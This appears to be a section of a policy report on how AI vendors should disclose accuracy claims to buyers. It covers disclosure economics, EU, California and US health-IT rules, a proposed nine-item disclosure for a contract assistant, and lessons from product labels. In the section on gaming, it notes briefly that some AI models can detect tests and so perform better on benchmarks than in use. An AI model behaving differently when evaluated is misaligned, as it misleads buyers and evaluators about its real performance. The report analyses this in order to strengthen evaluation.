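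Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their products will disclose it voluntarily. Suppose the accuracy of competing products is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each seller knows its own figure and can prove it, and buyers pay in proportion to the accuracy they expect. If no seller publishes its figure, buyers expect 50%, so every seller above 50% gains by publishing. Buyers then expect only 25% from the remaining sellers, so those between 25% and 50% publish too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain, so buyers can safely assume that a seller who publishes nothing has low accuracy.

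The conclusion changes if disclosure is expensive or some buyers don't notice silence. Let disclosure cost a seller as much as it would earn from c extra points of accuracy. A share a of buyers judge silence correctly, and the rest assume the average of 50. If sellers below some accuracy t stay silent, a seller at exactly t earns the same either way:

t − c = a · t/2 + (1 − a) · 50, so t = (c + 50(1 − a))/(1 − a/2).

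| Buyers who judge silence correctly | Cost of disclosure | Sellers who stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | Almost none |
| All | 10 points | 20% |
| Half | None | 33% |
| Half | 10 points | 47% |

The theory also assumes that sellers can withhold information but can't lie. AI vendors can easily publish a false or vague figure, and the law office in the earlier example would need about 100 hours of lawyers' time to check one. A suspicious buyer could read "92% (four attempts)" as only 47% on a single attempt, but the vendor's website doesn't mention the four attempts.

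Sellers may also have nothing to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some companies lack the information, those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Buyers can't distinguish a vendor that never tested its product from one that tested it and withheld a bad result. Vendors' other reasons for holding back, according to Kuehnert and colleagues, include legal risk and uncertainty about how readers will interpret an answer.

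Buyers don't judge silence as harshly as the theory requires. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people playing sellers withheld bad figures, and people playing buyers guessed that the hidden figures were better than they were. Missing results can also be hard to notice. Vendors must complete the AI FactSheet to join the GovAI Coalition, so they all appear to have answered, even though many gave no performance results.

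Salad dressing illustrates what a compulsory label can add. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, all the low-fat dressings in a study by Mathios (2000) had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied a lot in fat, but shoppers couldn't see the differences. Once labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share.

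### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act will give some deployers much of the information they need. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that state the accuracy the provider tested and the deployer can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also cover the system's expected lifetime and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the metrics used to measure accuracy.

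Providers who must state expected accuracy as well as tested accuracy have to consider how the product will work in use. But neither article explicitly requires them to report a margin of error, the number of attempts or the number of variants tried. The rules for stand-alone systems cover uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. Software that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but a private law office's contract assistant would not.

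These duties were due to start in August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards before the duties began. This is reasonable, because accuracy figures from different methods would be hard to compare, but a provider could state its result and describe its method without a common standard.

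A separate duty, in force since August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The Act's list of what developers must provide includes intended tasks, input formats and training data, but not test scores. The information goes to the vendor, and the law office has no right to see it.

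California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish each new model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Deployers learn almost nothing from these disclosures about how often a model gets ordinary work wrong, though the law was not intended to provide that information.

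### The US label for predictive health tools

The United States had a more useful rule for hospitals. From January 2025, federally certified patient-record software had to show 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool its developer supplied, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and monitoring. If a developer had no results on outside data, the software had to show that they were missing. Buyers could therefore notice when information was withheld or absent, as the 1981 theory requires.

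The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, advised clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" ONC proposed abolishing the source attributes a year later.

ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. It added that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened an attribute. The California Department of Justice (2026) replied to the proposal by citing its own inquiry into hospitals. Many hospitals had told the department that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important information secret.

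The California letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents considered AI transparency important. This is weak evidence that the attributes helped, because a hospital can value transparency without changing what it buys. ONC's argument was also weak, because the rule had been in force for only a year and the absence of public evidence may just mean that nobody had counted the readers, although the software's developers could have.

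The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the attributes were mainly for hospital purchasing, compliance and quality staff. A purchasing committee that read them once might avoid a bad product, even if no clinician ever opened them. The essay also notes that many clinical AI tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the attributes, some for the same reason.

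ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had planned to remove. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, also gives the figure of 14. ONC still abolished the source attributes and the related duty to manage risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. This estimate covers all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the AI information cost.

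| Rule | When it applies | What a deployer learns about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside other products | Tested and expected accuracy, the metric and known conditions |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Nothing directly, though the vendor learns about capabilities and limits |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Very little beyond intended uses and restrictions |
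| US source attributes | January 2025 to 28 December 2026 | Performance, validation and known limits of predictive tools |

For more than 11 months after 28 December 2026, none of these rules will require a vendor to give a deployer an accuracy figure. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and ask for them again with every model update.

### Guidance on reporting benchmark results

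The US standards institute NIST is writing voluntary guidance for people who run benchmarks. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft covers setting an objective, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It focuses on capabilities, though many of its practices also suit tests of other properties, such as robustness.

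A companion document, AI 800-3, explains how to calculate the uncertainty in a score. It helps to separate a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. A simple version of its statistical method is

log(p/(1 − p)) = A + E,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, A is the model's ability and E is how easy the question is. The method treats E as a random draw from a wider population of questions, so it can estimate how much a score would change with a new set. NIST tried this approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

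A buyer usually wants generalized accuracy, because its questions won't be in the benchmark. The margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider, as it was for Devstral-2, because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Even this wider margin applies only if the buyer's questions resemble those in the test.

Guidance for testers doesn't tell buyers what to conclude from a result. A July 2026 best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. It also leaves out the particular problems of testing agents. Buyers therefore need the test conditions in a form they can compare with their own work.

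### A minimum disclosure for one claim

A minimum disclosure could cover a single claim in nine items on one page. Most of the items correspond to conditions that were left out in the earlier examples. The Evaluation Cards and STREAM standards cover many more details, which suits researchers but may be too much for most vendors and buyers. The table shows the nine items for the claim that the September version of the invented contract assistant "finds the right clause in 90% of confidentiality agreements and 60% of leases".

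| Item | Vendor's entry |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | September model with the standard prompt and scaffold, which passes along the first 30 pages of a contract |
| Task population | One question about each of 300 confidentiality agreements and 300 leases, drawn at random from 12 law firms' English-language files |
| Attempts and computing budget | One attempt, with at most 30,000 tokens per question |
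| Results and 95% range | Confidentiality agreements: 270 of 300 correct (86–93%). Leases: 180 of 300 correct (54–65%) |
| Failure types | Confidentiality agreements: 26 wrong clauses, 4 clauses wrongly reported missing. Leases: 42 wrong clauses, 78 clauses missed because they came after page 30 |
| Who tested | The vendor ran the test. Outside lawyers marked the answers without knowing which version wrote them |
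| Variants tried | Ten, with the chosen one tested again on fresh cases. The results above come from the second test |
| Known differences from intended use | No scanned documents and no contracts in other languages |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model, prompt or scaffold |

The next table shows how the office that mostly handles confidentiality agreements would revise its estimate as it learned more. Nine-tenths of its questions are about those agreements, and the rest are about leases.

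| What the office knows | Estimated accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| The website claims 92% | 92% |
| The March test allowed four attempts | Between 47% and 92% |
| The vendor has since changed the model and scaffold | No usable figure |
| The September results for each kind of contract | 87% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%) |
| The margins of error | 84–90% |
| The test left out scans, which make up a fifth of the office's files | 84–90% on ordinary files, unknown on scans |

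An office with the opposite mix could use the disclosure to see that it should expect 63% and should probably not buy the assistant. The disclosure would also keep a cautious office from assuming the lowest figure, 47%, and turning down a product that suits confidentiality agreements well.

The vendor retested the variant it chose, so the office doesn't need to subtract anything for luck. Using that variant's first score instead could have raised the office's 87% by up to about 2.4 points on average.

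The failure types are useful because most of the lease errors have one cause. When the clause was within the first 30 pages, the assistant found it in 180 of 222 leases, or 81%. An office with short leases should use that figure instead of 60%. With the costs in the earlier example, where the assistant broke even at an error rate of about 20%, it would save the office only about half a minute per question on short leases. The office could test the assistant on scanned files before using it for them, and test everything else less thoroughly.

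### Whether buyers would use it

Research on fuel economy gives some reason to doubt that disclosure standards would help. Allcott and Knittel (2019) gave American car shoppers information about fuel costs in two experiments, one at car dealerships and one online. The information had no measurable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. But new cars already carried a fuel economy label, so many shoppers may have known what they needed, whereas buyers of AI products often start with no test results.

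The unit a label uses can also mislead. Larrick and Soll showed in 2008 that people misjudge fuel savings when they compare miles per gallon. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a 10-mpg car with a 20-mpg one saves 500 gallons, while going from 25 to 50 mpg saves only 200. The US fuel-economy label later added gallons per 100 miles. AI vendors could similarly report wrong answers per 100, because a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% looks small but halves the errors.

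Information seems to help buyers more when it matches their situation. US appliance labels give running costs based on national average prices and use. In an online experiment, Davis and Metcalf (2016) replaced these with figures for each participant's state. People spent about the same in total on efficient air conditioners, but those in states with heavy use and expensive electricity spent more, and those in other states spent less. This supports reporting an AI system's performance on confidentiality agreements separately from its performance on leases.

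A compulsory label can also change products even when few people read it. US food companies had to list trans fats from 2006, and many changed their recipes. Vesper and colleagues (2012) found that trans-fat levels in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Some cities restricted trans fats in the same period, so the fall can't all be attributed to labels. An AI vendor that had to print "78 clauses missed because they came after page 30" would have a good reason to remove the page limit.

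The evidence on restaurant hygiene grades is a reason not to expect too much from disclosure standards. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene, which restaurants display at the entrance. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), using better data, found no evidence that the grades reduced admissions. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and nearby counties without new grades showed the same improvement. Deployers should likewise check whether a disclosure rule reduces errors in use, because vendors could report better scores without reducing those errors.

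### How vendors could game it

Car makers found ways to make their cars perform better in official tests than on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that in 2001 new European cars used about 9% more fuel in practice than their official figures implied, and by the mid-2010s about 40% more. Volkswagen went further and wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The EU later added emissions tests on real roads. Some AI models can also detect tests, so a vendor's result on a familiar benchmark may similarly overstate how well a model performs in use.

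Publishing results can lead the people being measured to avoid difficult cases. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that hospitals and surgeons then avoided sicker patients, whose health outcomes worsened. An AI vendor could similarly leave difficult documents out of its test or make the product refuse them. To prevent this, the disclosure should describe how the vendor chose its test cases, count every refusal as a failure, and report the number of refusals separately.

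Outsiders would struggle most to check the number of variants. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before a test to separate records such as preregistration, where testers file their plans in advance, because published results seldom show them. A vendor could file its plan and test cases with an independent body before testing. It could still run secret trials, but to hide them it would have to lie in writing about a specific number. In the United States, the FTC could treat that lie as an ordinary false claim.

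Occasional outside checks make lying riskier. American car makers measure most fuel economy figures themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency retests some of the cars. In 2012 Hyundai and Kia admitted overstating many of their figures after the agency's tests produced lower ones. They compensated customers and later agreed to pay a $100 million penalty. An AI disclosure rule without retesting would probably lead to more careless and dishonest disclosures.

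### Updates, secrets and small vendors

AI products change much faster than cars or packaged foods, so a capability claim has to expire whenever the vendor changes the tested configuration. A vendor that updates its product every week can't pay lawyers to grade 600 answers each time, but it could automatically rerun a smaller set of questions and order a full test if the results change. The Regulatory Review suggests making source attributes machine-readable and giving each version its own record. Purchasing software could then warn the buyer on the day a disclosure expires.

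The disclosure exposes few secrets. The vendor needs to identify its prompt and scaffold but doesn't have to publish them, and it can keep the test cases private. Competitors would learn that the scaffold passes along 30 pages, but customers with long leases need to know that. If a failure type would reveal a security weakness, an independent tester could examine it and publish a general description. Tests related to weapons need more secrecy, and STREAM already provides a way to handle that.

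Cost is a more serious problem for small vendors. Having two lawyers mark all 600 answers would take 200 hours, twice as long as the law office's acceptance test. A vendor with ten customers can't spread that cost as widely as one with a thousand. But if the vendor didn't run its test and 50 law offices each ran their own 100-hour test instead, the testing would take 5,000 hours in total.

A small vendor could also use a smaller test and report the wider range. If its system correctly answered 54 of 60 questions about confidentiality agreements, the 95% range would be 80–95%. A vendor with no results could write "not tested". Buyers could then decide whether a low price made up for the uncertainty, and new companies could enter the market without a large testing budget.

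### What else buyers need

Even an honest disclosure can miss errors the vendor doesn't know about. The table compares other sources of evidence and protection by the errors each is best at catching.

| Complement | Error it catches best | Error it easily misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Selected scores, favourable settings and leaked test questions | Problems on work unlike the test |
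| Reports of failures in use | Rare harm, unfamiliar inputs and changes over time | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Certification | Missing tests, records or controls | Poor accuracy, unless the certificate requires a result |
| Insurance | Underestimated costs of expensive failures | Frequent small errors and losses the policy excludes |
| Warranties | Exaggeration by a seller that knows its product is weak | Mistakes the buyer can't detect or prove |

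Testers need some independence from the company that pays them. Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. Under "who tested", an AI vendor should therefore also state who chose and paid the tester.

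NIST has launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen, so the models are much less likely to have been trained on the test material. It will begin with models that interpret both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. A law office could use the results of such a programme to learn which model is better, but it would still need evidence about the software built around the model in its assistant and about how the assistant handles the office's own contracts.

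Reports of failures in use describe the product that people have installed. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the pilot's first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned this only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court for the records.

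In Texas, WISeR's AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Some of these cases may not have been AI errors, since the software may have been designed to refer doubtful requests to people. A useful failure report would separate wrong refusals from referrals.

People also fail to report most problems. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found that a median of 94% went unreported. AI failures may be even harder to count because a confident wrong answer often looks like a right one. A law office could estimate its error rate better from weekly random checks than from complaints.

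Certification helps only if the certifier checks something the buyer cares about. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's policies and processes, and a company can meet it without its AI systems reaching any particular accuracy. A lax certificate may also attract untrustworthy companies. Edelman (2011) found that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, because TRUSTe checked little and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from being certified.

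Insurers have their own money at stake when they judge a product. In 2025 Armilla, which assesses AI systems, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer with many customers can also see rare, expensive failures that a single office might never encounter. But new products have little claims history, so insurers may charge too much or exclude them. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American liability insurers in January 2026, so a deployer needs to check whether its existing policy still covers AI errors.

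Grossman's 1981 argument included warranties, because a seller that can't prove its quality in advance can promise to pay if the product fails. Suppose the contract assistant costs $1,000 a month and the vendor refunds $2 for each wrong answer. With 2,000 questions a month, a vendor whose assistant is wrong 10% of the time refunds $400 and keeps $600. A vendor whose assistant is wrong 40% of the time refunds $1,600 and loses $600, so it has good reason not to offer the refund.

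The vendor would have to limit this promise to the kinds of contract it had tested, or an office with long leases could reclaim most of its fee. Counting every error would also cause disputes and cost more than $2 per error. The parties could instead have someone check a random sample each month and estimate the refund from it. A very small vendor might still be unable to pay, in which case the office would need an insurer to back the warranty or the right to end the contract.
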